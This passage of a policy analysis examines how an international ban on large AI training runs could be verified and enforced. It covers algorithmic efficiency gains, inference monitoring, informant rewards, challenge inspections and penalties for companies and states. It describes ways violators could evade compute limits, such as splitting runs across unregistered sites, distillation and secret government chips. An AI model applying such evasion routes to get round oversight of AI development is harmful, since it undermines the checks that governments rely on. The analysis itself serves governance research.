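The arithmetic follows from the six operations per parameter that training needs for each token. The backward pass takes about twice as much work as the forward pass, as Rahman and Tajdari note, so producing a token takes two operations per parameter and learning from it takes six more. If the model learns from every token it produces, inference makes up a quarter of the total. If it learns from one token in ten, the share is:

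**(10 × 2) ÷ (10 × 2 + 6) ≈ 77 per cent**

Generating text often takes an even larger share of chip time, because the chips spend much of that time waiting for memory. A treaty that counted only the updates would leave out most of such a run. A treaty that counted every answer would need a way to distinguish answers meant for training from those meant for customers, even though the chips produce both in the same way.

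None of the four experiments on recognising training from power readings lists reinforcement learning among its training workloads, which is a serious gap in the evidence. Reinforcement learning still involves the parameter update that Gargiulo and Kulp found so distinctive, but the update may take up a much smaller part of the recording. Their 97 per cent accuracy may therefore not apply to the methods developers now use to improve their strongest models.

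The legal distinction between training and running a model is more durable, because it depends only on whether the model's parameters change. If a data centre declares that it runs one fixed model, inspectors can rerun some of its queries on a registered copy and compare the answers. Once exact reruns are possible, a changed model should soon produce answers that don't match. These checks are likely to remain useful for longer than those that try to recognise training by its pattern of power use.

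Even chips that are used only for inference may need supervision, because a model can write training data for its successor or help invent better training methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers classifying what models do so that inspectors can spot forbidden research. This would work only if monitoring covered virtually all the relevant chips, because inference needs so few of them. MIRI's draft says nobody knows how hard it would be to monitor inference.

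### Keeping secrets from inspectors

Companies worry that any of these checks could expose their trade secrets, and governments will not let a rival read their military files. Inspectors therefore need a way to determine whether chips were used for forbidden training without seeing this confidential information.

Power meters reveal relatively little, but they still pose some risk. Researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the structure of neural networks and even their parameters. A meter that takes two readings a second for a whole building should reveal much less than a probe that takes ten million a second from one chip. The two sides would have to agree on how much detail the inspectors could have.

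Reruns are more sensitive because the checking computer needs the model and the data. One way to protect them is confidential computing, a hardware feature that runs a program both sides have approved on encrypted information and releases only the result. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. The UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that current versions could resist attacks from every government.

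A jointly guarded facility would depend less on the chips' own security. In one arrangement, the inspecting side supplies and protects the computers, while the owner controls the surrounding room and everything that leaves it, which might be only a "pass" or "fail" result. Harack and colleagues propose building such a data centre on neutral ground, and consider it workable even for secret military uses of AI. They also advise governments to keep AI data centres away from sensitive sites such as missile bases, so that inspectors don't need access to those sites.

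Some governments will still ask to exempt their classified chips. An exemption for 1,000 H100s would be tolerable under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, but under MIRI's ceiling it would give each government enough compute for one forbidden training run a month.

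## How falling compute requirements weaken the limit

A ban on training runs above a fixed number of FLOP would weaken over time, even if inspectors could ensure that every registered chip was used only as permitted, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Researchers call this a gain in algorithmic efficiency, although some of it comes from better training data. If efficiency doubles, a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP can produce a model as capable as one that used to take 10^24 FLOP.

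OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and gpt-oss-20b (2025) took about the same compute to train, but the newer model scores much higher on MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge. From this and similar comparisons, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of two to five each year.

### How fast the requirement falls

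The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023, which showed how well each predicted the next word in standard collections of text. They assumed that prediction error falls in a regular way as a model gets more parameters and data, and that better methods make each parameter and each piece of data count for more every year:

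**error = A ÷ (effective parameters)^a + B ÷ (effective data)^b**

Ho and colleagues fitted this equation to the results and found that the compute needed for a given error halved about every 8.4 months. That is a gain of 2.7 times a year, which later writers usually round to three. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, on its own reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of progress. Both figures are rough. In the published version of the paper, Ho and colleagues put the halving time between 2 and 22 months.

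That study covered data only up to 2023 and left out post-training. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by MIRI's Aaron Scher, covers 2023 to 2025 and includes it. For each level of performance on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher found the least compute anyone had used to reach it and measured how quickly that amount fell. The median rate was a 16-fold reduction per year, and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, which Alibaba had released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute.

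A reader replied that the method was unreliable because its results for different performance levels ranged from 1.15 times a year to more than 19,000. Newer models are also more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks, and many use more compute for each answer. Scher's overall guess is 20 times a year, with a range from 2 to 200.

Other recent estimates are lower. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a gain of four to eight times a year, based on two families of Meta's models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) starts from the falling price of running open models at a fixed benchmark score, then removes the effect of cheaper hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts the remaining gain at about 3.2 times a year. In the Epoch AI article, Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, now guesses 10 times a year for all training, with a likely range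 of 2 to 50.

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher measured how fast others catch up once someone reaches a given level. Catching up is easier than leading because developers can train a small model on a larger one's output, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's performance with 3 per cent of the training compute. Under a ban, nobody could legally train a stronger model for others to copy. Scher's fast rates are therefore a better guide to how soon people could recreate the models of 2026 with little compute than to how soon they could surpass them.

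### Whether the gains depend on large runs

The progress measured so far took place while training runs were growing enormously, and some of it may have depended on that growth. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without well-known improvements. Most helped only a little, and by the same factor at every size. The big exception was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which saved more compute the larger the run. They extrapolate that efficiency rose 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.1 times a year, for a developer who kept up with the largest runs. For very small runs, it rose less than a hundredfold over the same period.

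Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that if gains in algorithmic efficiency come mostly from bigger runs, MIRI's proposed ban would slow those gains by stopping runs from growing, and its limit would last longer than MIRI expects. Using an earlier version of the same results, Forethought estimates that the compute requirement at a fixed 10^18 FLOP halved about every 13 months, falling by a factor of about 1.9 a year. Nearly all of that decline came from the transformer.

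This is a good reason to doubt that efficiency would keep improving at its recent pace under a ban. However, the largest experiments used only about 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of MIRI's ceiling, and did not test better data. Ho thinks data may explain much of the recent progress, since GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 look fairly similar in design despite being almost six years apart. Better data might keep lowering the compute requirement even if training runs stopped growing. MIRI's ceiling is also high enough for developers to keep getting the full benefit of the transformer. It would mainly deprive them of methods that help only in larger runs.

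### What it takes to stand still

A compute limit has to fall as fast as efficiency rises to keep out the same models. The table assumes that efficiency triples every year. It starts from MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP and its limit of 16 H100s per unregistered cluster, which together impose a two-year delay.

| Years after the ban begins | Ceiling needed to keep out the same models | Cluster limit needed to keep the two-year delay | Time 16 H100s would take to train such a model |
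|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100s | 730 days |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 5.3 | 243 days |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1.8 | 81 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 0.6 | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 0.2 | 9 days |

If governments left the cluster limit unchanged, a training run that took two years at the start would take nine days after four years. If they lowered the limit to keep pace with efficiency gains, it would fall below a single H100 in the third year. After four years it would be a fifth of an H100, about the speed of one of the fastest gaming graphics cards, and governments would have to monitor home computers. They would reach that point after a little over six years if efficiency doubled each year, and in less than two if it rose tenfold each year.

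The United States and China would also both have to agree to each reduction, which would extend the rules to owners who had broken none the year before. The last rows are the least certain. Ho and colleagues found no strong evidence that modern methods let extremely small models match much larger ones, so compute requirements may stop falling before home computers can meet them.

### Wider access without a leader

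Falling compute requirements help large developers as well as small ones. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe an "access effect", in which more people can afford to train a model of a given ability. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, because hardware got cheaper and methods improved. They also describe a "performance effect", in which the same budget buys a better model. The largest developers therefore stay ahead even as others reach their earlier results.

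Pilz and colleagues see some safety value in that lead. The largest developers will probably discover dangerous abilities first, so governments can focus on overseeing a few companies and prepare before the abilities spread. The leaders could also use their stronger models for defence, for example to find software flaws before attackers exploit them with weaker models.

A ban on the largest runs would remove most of this advantage. Better methods would still improve the best model that anyone could train with 10^24 FLOP. But a run of that size costs around a million dollars, so many companies could afford one if inspectors approved it, and none could use more compute to stay ahead. Models from before the ban would remain the strongest for some years, and governments could use them for defence, but the limit on post-training would restrict how much anyone could improve them. Once newer models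 trained with 10^24 FLOP had caught up, a violator who secretly used 10^25 FLOP might have the most capable model in the world.

How much the loss of early warning matters depends on the danger. Early warning is valuable if a new model can write cyberattacks, because others can prepare before the ability spreads. It is much less valuable if the first sign of danger is a system that its developer cannot control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would replace some of the lost warning by testing models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. If models trained with the same amount of compute kept getting more capable, officials would know to lower the limits.

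### Published models and longer answers

A violator can save far more compute by starting from a published model. The parameters of the leading open models of 2026 take up about a terabyte, according to *The Closing Window*, so a copy fits on a portable drive. A government that wanted to withdraw a model could not even prove that it had deleted its own copies, because ordinary training puts copies on many chips and repeatedly saves the model.

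Post-training can add a lot of ability with little computation. The Epoch AI article cites a 2023 analysis in which individual post-training techniques usually improved models as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. Teaching models to reason at length had about the same effect as a tenfold increase on some science and mathematics benchmarks. MIRI's cap of 10^23 FLOP on post-training is already weak, since 16 H100s can pass it in 73 days. If post-training became ten times as efficient, the same cluster could produce the same improvement in about a week.

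A model can also perform better without any change to its parameters by using more compute for each answer, for example to write out a long chain of reasoning or to produce many answers and choose the best. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such methods as a further source of capability after training, and a training ban does not cover them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times more training compute can cut inference compute by a factor of about 10. If the reverse also holds, a developer limited to a tenth or even a hundredth of the training compute could make up the difference by using about ten times as much compute for each answer.

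For some harmful tasks, that extra cost would hardly matter. Scher cites a study in which language models produced working software exploits for about $24 each, and a price of $240 would deter few criminals. The hardest problems may take so much inference that only a large data centre could handle them, and inspectors would already be watching the chips there. Longer answers therefore weaken a ban most for tasks that are dangerous but fairly cheap.

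### Restricting research

To address this, MIRI proposes restricting research into more efficient training, though it concedes that such a restriction is "controversial and normally a bad idea". It argues that a limit on compute alone would let capabilities keep rising through better methods until consumer computers became dangerous. It also fears that a sudden advance like the transformer could make the limits too loose with little warning. And if somebody developed an alternative to today's neural networks that needed far fewer chips, the whole system of chip controls would fail.

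The draft agreement would forbid research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or makes the agreement harder to verify, but allow work on narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Governments would check compliance through intelligence work, interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers. MIRI thinks this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The list of approved training methods would also help, because an unfamiliar technique in an inspected run would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

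Research is much harder to police than large training runs. At the speed MIRI assumes, 16 H100s could repeat a 10^18 FLOP experiment, the largest that Gundlach and colleagues ran, in about a minute. *The Closing Window* warns that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that governments may not let foreign inspectors into classified programmes. A state with no secret programme would then struggle to prove that it had none. Rules on research would also be hard to write. MIRI's definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes techniques such as prompting, which do not change a model's parameters. Yet better use of inference is one of the sudden advances MIRI fears.

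Forbidding the publication of more efficient training methods would also restrict the speech of honest researchers. A method that reduces the compute needed for dangerous training may also save a hospital money on a harmless model. The case for accepting these harms depends on how much the restrictions would add to a cap on training. Forethought thinks they would add less than MIRI supposes, because the cap would itself slow progress on such methods. Researchers often have to try a method at large scale to learn whether it works there, and a ban would prevent them from doing so.

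Falling compute requirements weaken the limit more the longer the ban lasts. Suppose that the smallest dangerous run needs a hundred times the compute allowed when the ban begins. That margin would last 30 years only if efficiency improved by no more than about 17 per cent a year, and even the slow estimates are that it roughly doubles each year. Forethought's argument may be enough to show that a ban of two or three years doesn't need research restrictions. For a ban lasting decades, as MIRI envisages, the cap would have to nearly halt efficiency progress. Nobody knows whether it would, because compute has grown throughout the period that researchers have studied.

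Restrictions on algorithms research would work poorly without a cap on training compute, because as runs grow, the best methods save more compute and become easier to notice, even when researchers test them badly. Forethought makes this criticism of *AI 2040*, which proposes letting the largest runs grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035 while slowing progress in algorithms.

### When AI does the research

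Restrictions on human researchers would achieve much less if AI systems could do the research, and a ban that permits inference would leave many AI systems running. These systems already help with some of the research. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, completed very demanding pieces of code on about 2 per cent of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8 per cent a year later. This suggests faster programming but does not show how much AI speeds up the discovery of better training methods.

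If AI systems took over the research entirely, each improvement might bring the next one sooner. In economists' models, progress speeds up if doubling the total research effort more than doubles efficiency, and otherwise slows down. Epoch AI reports estimates on both sides of this threshold. Ho doubts that progress would become explosive, because new methods need large test runs, but still gives roughly a 15 per cent chance to a 100,000-fold efficiency gain in one year. A gain of that size would reduce a training run of 10^27 FLOP to 10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100s can complete in a week.

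A ban would make such a leap less likely, since AI researchers could not run large tests either. A July 2026 report on Epoch AI's list adds that millions of AI researchers might struggle to divide their work and combine the results. But they could still search for better data and run huge numbers of small experiments, so the compute requirement would probably fall faster than with human researchers alone. To prevent this, inspectors would have to control what permitted models work on, as well as what chips are used to train.

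### How long denial could hold

The time before a limit fails depends on the margin between it and the smallest dangerous run, and on how fast efficiency improves:

**years = log(dangerous run ÷ ceiling) ÷ log(yearly gain)**

| Smallest dangerous run when the ban begins | Slow: 2 times a year | Medium: 3 times a year | Fast: 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the ceiling | 3.3 years | 2.1 years | 1 year |
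| 100 times | 6.6 years | 4.2 years | 2 years |
| 1,000 times | 10 years | 6.3 years | 3 years |

The slow rate is close to the estimates by Forethought and by Gundlach and colleagues, and the medium rate is close to the 2024 estimate. The fast rate is Ho's best guess for unrestricted progress. If training is capped and research is somewhat limited, the slow or medium rate seems more likely for abilities that no model has yet, while the fast rate is more plausible for copying existing models.

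Training GPT-6 Astra reportedly took nearly 10^27 FLOP, about a thousand times MIRI's ceiling. At these rates, a developer could train an equally capable model within the ceiling after ten, about six, or three years, respectively. Because MIRI derived its cluster limit from the ceiling, an unregistered cluster of 16 H100s could by then train such a model by running for two years. A fast gaming computer could do the same after another six, four or two years.

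A ceiling of 10^26 FLOP would be much easier to enforce at first, but it would be only a tenth of a 10^27 FLOP run and would last one to three years. Governments could make the limit last longer by lowering the ceiling later, until the clusters they had to find became too small to detect.

Denying chips to outside states would become less effective in the same way. At the speed MIRI assumes for 8-bit training, a state limited to 1,000 H100s can perform about 2.3 × 10^25 operations in nine months. If efficiency triples each year, it could match a present-day run of 10^26 FLOP after about 16 months without smuggling in any more chips.

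## Why detection and penalties are still needed

Denial works best against people who have no chips, but the organisations most able to break a training ban already own them. Five technology companies hold most of the world's AI computing capacity, and a ban that permitted inference would let them keep it. Refusing to sell these companies more chips would not stop them from training on the ones they have, but inspectors can make it hard for them to do so in secret.

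Some chips will be missing from any register, and governments can overrule their own registrars. If a defence ministry wants 20,000 H100s left off the list, the civil servants who keep it will probably obey. The ministry could use those chips to finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about five months without smuggling anything. Every register also has a size below which sites don't have to register. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) found that a violator could, at extra cost, exceed the proposed training limits by spreading a run across sites below that size.

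### How denial gives detection more time

Suppose that investigators have a 5 per cent chance of discovering a secret training run in any given month. The figure is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real one. If the months are independent of one another, the chance of discovery within *n* months is:

**1 − (1 − 0.05)^n**

Investigators would have about a 19 per cent chance of discovering a four-month run. If denial left the violator with a sixth of the chips, the same run would take 24 months, and the chance would rise to about 71 per cent. The table shows how these figures change with the monthly chance of discovery.

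| Monthly chance of discovery | 4-month run | 9-month run | 24-month run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 8% | 17% | 38% |
| 5 per cent | 19% | 37% | 71% |
| 10 per cent | 34% | 61% | 92% |

In practice, the outcome in one month would not be independent of the outcomes in earlier months. A site that has escaped notice for a year is probably well hidden, so investigators are less likely than average to find it in the thirteenth month. Suppose that half of all secret sites have a 10 per cent chance of discovery each month and the other half are impossible to find. The average chance in the first month is still 5 per cent, but investigators would discover only 46 per cent of 24-month runs.

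A violator with fewer chips also has a smaller site to hide. If a tenth of the chips meant a tenth of the monthly chance of discovery, denial would not help detection. A three-month run at 5 per cent a month has about a 14 per cent chance of being discovered, and so does the same run stretched to 30 months at 0.5 per cent a month. Denial therefore helps detection only if the monthly chance of discovery falls proportionally less than the number of chips.

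As a secret project gets smaller, the chance that satellites will detect it probably falls faster than the chance that an informant will report it. A site with 1,000 chips looks like any other building, but a project of any size needs researchers and engineers. If chips are scarce, it also needs dealers, couriers and landlords whom an ordinary buyer would not need. If each of 50 people who know about a project has one chance in a thousand of reporting it in a given month, the chance that at least one does so is about 5 per cent. With 200 people, it is about 18 per cent.

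Officials also need time to act on what they discover, but this delay matters much less when the training run is long. Suppose they take two months to confirm a tip and shut the site down. To stop a four-month run before it finishes, they must hear of it by the end of month 2, and at the 5 per cent rate they have only a 10 per cent chance of doing so. For a 24-month run, they have until the end of month 22, and the chance rises to 68 per cent.

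Detection and penalties also make compute denial more effective. An informant who exposes a secret cluster can reveal who supplied it, which lets officials close the smuggling route. The threat of prison makes dealers charge more or leave the trade, so the next violator gets fewer chips for the same money.

### Rewards for informants

The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which the Senate passed by unanimous consent on 20 May 2026, is the most detailed American plan for paying informants about chips. It would give people who report breaches of export controls 10 to 30 per cent of the fine that the Commerce Department collects (Congressional Record, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, 2026). Foreigners could also claim the reward, which matters because so much of the smuggling passes through Southeast Asia. Informants could report anonymously, although the department may require their names before it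 pays them.

The department would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, to open an investigation. That is faster than the Megaspeed inquiry and fast enough to interrupt a violator who needs 292 days to reach 10^26 FLOP with 10,000 H100s, but the same violator could reach 10^25 FLOP in 29 days. An employer who punished an informant would have to reinstate them and pay double their lost wages, plus legal costs.

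The rewards could be large. In 2023 Seagate, which makes hard drives, agreed to pay $300 million for selling drives to Huawei without the required licences. Under the bill, a tip that led to a fine of that size would earn the informant between $30 million and $90 million. Sen. Mark Warner's office cites reports of at least eight smuggling networks that have each made deals worth more than $100 million (*Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). The office says the programme is modelled on the one run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator. The SEC had paid informants more than $2 billion by late 2024, including nearly $279 million to one person.

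A share of the fine is a poor reward for whistleblowers if the fine cannot be collected. A shell company may have spent all its money on chips, and a foreign government will refuse to pay. The bill also covers only export violations, so an engineer in Virginia who reported a forbidden training run on legally owned chips that were never exported would get nothing. A training ban would need a broader reward scheme, probably one that paid fixed sums from public funds.

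Compliance staff and internal auditors, the people most likely to notice a violation, generally cannot claim a reward until 120 days after they have warned their employer. A company with about 24,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in that time. They can skip the wait in some cases, such as when they reasonably believe the company is obstructing an investigation, and anyone willing to give up the reward can report at once.

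The bill doesn't offer immunity from prosecution either, so a technician who has already helped with a violation has good reason to keep quiet. A training ban could address this by promising automatic immunity to the first member of a secret project who confesses before an investigation has started. The US Justice Department began making this offer to companies in price-fixing cartels in 1993, and applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month.

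The bill is not yet law. After the Senate vote, it was waiting at the desk for further action, according to wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025). A House committee had approved a companion bill in April, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025). Both bills will lapse in early January 2027 if Congress has not passed them by then.

Informants take much greater risks when the violator is their own government. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who revealed details of Israel's nuclear weapons programme to a British newspaper in 1986, spent 18 years in prison. MIRI's draft agreement would offer researchers rewards and safe harbour for exposing secret projects. For someone inside a state project, safe harbour would have to include resettlement abroad, probably with their family.

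### Following the money

Financial records are most useful against companies and private groups, which have to pay for chips and electricity through banks. In the Texas case involving $160 million of smuggled H100s and H200s, prosecutors traced more than $50 million of the funding to China. Investigators can also use payment records to find the people behind a shell company when the sales record shows only the company's name.

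Banks have strong reasons to cooperate. BNP Paribas, a French bank, agreed in 2014 to pay $8.9 billion for handling payments that broke American sanctions. If governments made banks liable for financing unregistered clusters, a loan officer would ask to see the registration before lending money for 10,000 chips. But buyers of 108 chips might not need a loan, and their payments would look much like payments for office equipment.

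A state can avoid most of this by paying from a secret budget through a bank it controls. Its foreign suppliers still have to receive the money somewhere, so financial records can reveal what it imports, though they are of little use against a state that makes its own chips.

### Challenge inspections and intelligence

A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a site that its government has not declared. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request one anywhere in another member's territory, and the other member cannot refuse. Three-quarters of the convention's executive council can block a request, but only within 12 hours. The host country can still keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country.

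A delay of four and a half days is too long for inspections of AI chips, because the chips could be removed in a van. Inspectors at a chemical plant can test the walls for residue, but chips leave none. Inspectors looking for chips would have to rely on equipment that is harder to remove, such as heavy power cables and cooling pipes, and satellites would have to watch the roads during the delay.

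The convention's members have also been very reluctant to use the power. None requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years after the convention took effect in 1997. A government that requests one accuses another in public, may reveal what its spies know, and looks foolish if inspectors find nothing.

MIRI's plan would let the United States and China order inspections of random sites as well as suspected ones. A random inspection doesn't imply an accusation, so it is easier to request, but inspectors will seldom find anything without a lead. If one of 1,000 possible buildings contains a secret cluster and inspectors visit 100 of them a year, they have a 10 per cent chance of finding it that year, or less than 1 per cent a month.

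Intelligence agencies supply leads, and may be the only source against a determined government. In September 2009 the American, British and French leaders revealed that Iran was building a secret uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges. Their agencies had watched the plant for years, and it was not yet operating. Syria hid a nuclear reactor more successfully, building it over about six years and nearly finishing it before Israel bombed it in September 2007.

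Both projects required major construction whose purpose was hard to disguise. Chips can go into an existing data centre that has real customers, so spies would have to learn what the owner was doing there. For that, they would need an informant or an intercepted message more often than a satellite image. Intelligence agencies are also unwilling to publish such evidence, but a government asked to impose sanctions on a neighbour may want more than another country's word.

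### Registering memory as well as speed

MIRI's 2026 paper proposes a change to the register that would make other kinds of detection easier. The original rule was based only on a cluster's speed. The new one would also cover any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the total in 16 H100s, even if its chips were slow. A model has to fit in memory during training, so speed alone doesn't fully measure what a cluster can do.

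This measure mainly works against violators who try to stay below the registration limit. MIRI estimates that it would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered chips and require five times as many sites. Setting up and maintaining those sites would take far more technicians, any of whom might report the project. The measure would do nothing about a government that ignores its own register.

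The new rule would also increase the number of honest owners who have to register. For example, a university laboratory with two servers, each containing eight Nvidia H200 chips, would have to register because the servers have about 2,250 gigabytes of memory in total. They are no faster than 16 H100s, so they fall within the original speed limit. As chip makers add memory to each new generation, the rule would cover smaller and smaller groups of chips unless someone revised it.

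### Penalties for companies and people

California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Renting enough H100s for a training run of 10^26 FLOP would have cost about $350 million at 2023 prices, so the largest fine for a violation is about 0.3 per cent of that cost. A fine of that size may be enough to make a company publish a safety report, which is the kind of duty SB 53 imposes, but it would not make a company abandon a model it expected to earn billions.

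A federal bill, the AI Risk Evaluation Act, would go further by setting up a testing programme for advanced AI at the Energy Department and fining violators at least $1 million a day, according to Congress Docket. The minimum fine for a 90-day run would be $90 million, about a quarter of the rental cost. According to the bill's text on congress.wiki, the programme would also have to propose ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing continuously. Such monitoring could eventually support denial and detection.

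How large a fine has to be depends on the chance of being caught. If a company cares only about money and keeps its gains either way, a fine deters it when:

**fine > gain ÷ chance of being caught**

To deter a company from training a forbidden model worth $1 billion, the fine would have to exceed $5 billion if investigators catch 19 per cent of violators, but only about $1.4 billion if they catch 71 per cent. A small company could not pay either sum. Once a fine is large enough to bankrupt a company, raising it further adds no deterrence, so the law has to threaten the people in charge with penalties.

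The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, provides for prison sentences of up to 20 years. Sanders and Casar compare these to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk, a government technology publication, describes as forced dissolution and the loss of the company's charter. People who wilfully break American export controls already face up to 20 years in prison, so the maximum sentence could be the same for smuggling chips as for using them to build a superintelligence.

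*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill's pause on advanced AI would cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. Once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written its rules, developers of advanced AI would need a charter from it. They would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

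The bill relies mainly on access to laboratories' computing hardware. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports that AI laboratories would have to open all their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres, to the head of the department. The department could also adjust the threshold for "advanced" AI as the technology changed. Sanders and Casar's summary mentions export controls as a tool of foreign policy, but it doesn't include a chip register or limit who may buy chips domestically. The bill would therefore help inspectors detect violations by known laboratories but would do much less to help them find unknown laboratories.

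The offence may be too broad to enforce fairly. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical analysis from a libertarian magazine, notes that the bill also bans developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system with one of six "precursor" traits. One trait is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, which the bill's sponsors say current models have. If they are right, the leading laboratories would be breaking the law as soon as it took effect. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

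A FLOP limit is easier for a court to apply than a ban on particular traits, because a developer can calculate the size of a run beforehand but cannot reliably predict the model's traits. A developer who faces 20 years in prison for guessing wrong may decide to do less dangerous work, which is what the sponsors want. But a developer who discovers a banned trait after training has a strong reason to hide it from the department. Immunity for prompt reporting would help with this as well.

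When the bill was introduced, Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats won control in November, and Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" covering only AI that builds better AI. Such a bill would be easier to pass but harder to enforce by counting operations, because much of the research could consist of many small experiments.

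### Penalties for states

No court can imprison a government, so other states have to punish it. Sanctions are the usual first step. The UN Security Council has imposed sanctions on North Korea since the country's first nuclear test in October 2006, but North Korea carried out five more tests by the end of 2017. Sanctions can still work on a government that depends on foreign trade and has not yet committed itself to breaking the ban, though they seldom work within a month.

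Cutting off a state's supply of chips is a more specific penalty, and it also reduces the state's ability to violate the ban again. But it works slowly. If chips last about five years and their ages are evenly spread, a state that has 100,000 H100s when its supply is cut off will still have about 80,000 a year later. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would then take 37 days instead of 29. The penalty is more effective as a threat to a government that plans to buy many more chips, and it hardly affects one that makes its own.

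*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would let members take "protective actions" as a last resort if sanctions and visa bans failed. These include sabotage through cyberattacks and military strikes on AI hardware. Members could use them against states inside or outside the agreement when they had credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence. Under the draft, members would promise not to retaliate against a state that followed the rules, but states outside the agreement would not have made that promise.

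An attack can succeed and still make the problem worse. Syria did not strike back after Israel destroyed its reactor in 2007, but Iraq put more people and money into a secret weapons programme after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. A state that lost one data centre to a missile would have good reason to scatter its remaining chips among ordinary buildings, where they would be harder to find. If the state had nuclear weapons, the attack could start a disaster far worse than most forbidden training runs would cause.

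False alarms make this more dangerous. Suppose that intelligence agencies examine 1,000 suspicious sites, two of which are training forbidden models. If the agencies catch 90 per cent of real violations and wrongly accuse 1 per cent of innocent sites, they will raise about 12 alarms, about ten of them false. These numbers are invented, but false alarms tend to outnumber real ones when violations are rare. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 largely because they believed it had chemical and biological weapons, but a search team of more than a thousand people then failed to find any stockpiles.

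Challenge inspections can greatly reduce this risk, because an inspector inside the building can usually clear an innocent owner, and a wrongly accused government has a strong reason to let inspectors in. Inspections take days or weeks. Compute denial makes military enforcement safer because a coalition has time to inspect first if the violator needs months to finish a run. By contrast, a state with 100,000 H100s can reach 10^24 FLOP in seven hours, so anyone who tried to stop such a run by force would have to attack on the first alarm.

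### Whether strong penalties would be enough

Barkley and Chinault's principle of punishing harmful conduct instead of restricting computers could also apply to a training ban. Governments would impose very long prison sentences for forbidden runs, with no registers, purchase limits or resident inspectors. Honest owners would lose nothing, and governments would save a great deal of money.

This could work fairly well on established companies. Their executives have careers and families, their employees can report them, and few of them would risk 20 years in prison to train a better model. If investigators caught 19 per cent of violators, the expected sentence would be nearly four years per violation, even at the 5 per cent monthly rate and without compute denial. At 71 per cent, it would be about 14 years. Studies of ordinary crime generally find that people respond more to the chance of being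 caught than to the length of the sentence, so the real difference in deterrence is probably larger than these averages suggest.

Penalties deter people much less when they don't expect to face them. A group that believes it is about to build a superintelligence may also believe that no court will be able to punish its members afterwards. Idealists may accept prison in exchange for building a model they think will cure diseases, and careless developers may not realise until afterwards that they have broken the law.

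Punishment also comes too late if one violation can cause irreversible harm. For most crimes, including murder and fraud, societies accept that some will occur because preventing them all would require intolerable surveillance, and society survives the ones that do. Supporters of a training ban think a single forbidden model could kill everyone. If they are right, a law that deters 99 out of 100 would-be violators has still failed, and keeping chips from the hundredth is worth a lot of inconvenience to everyone else. The case for relying on penalties is much stronger if forbidden models would do only limited damage.

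How much a ban must rely on detection and penalties also depends on the size of the forbidden run. Denial has a reasonable chance of preventing most actors from getting enough chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP, and penalties can deal with those who already have them. To stop runs of 10^24 FLOP, governments would have to depend mainly on informants and the fear of prison.
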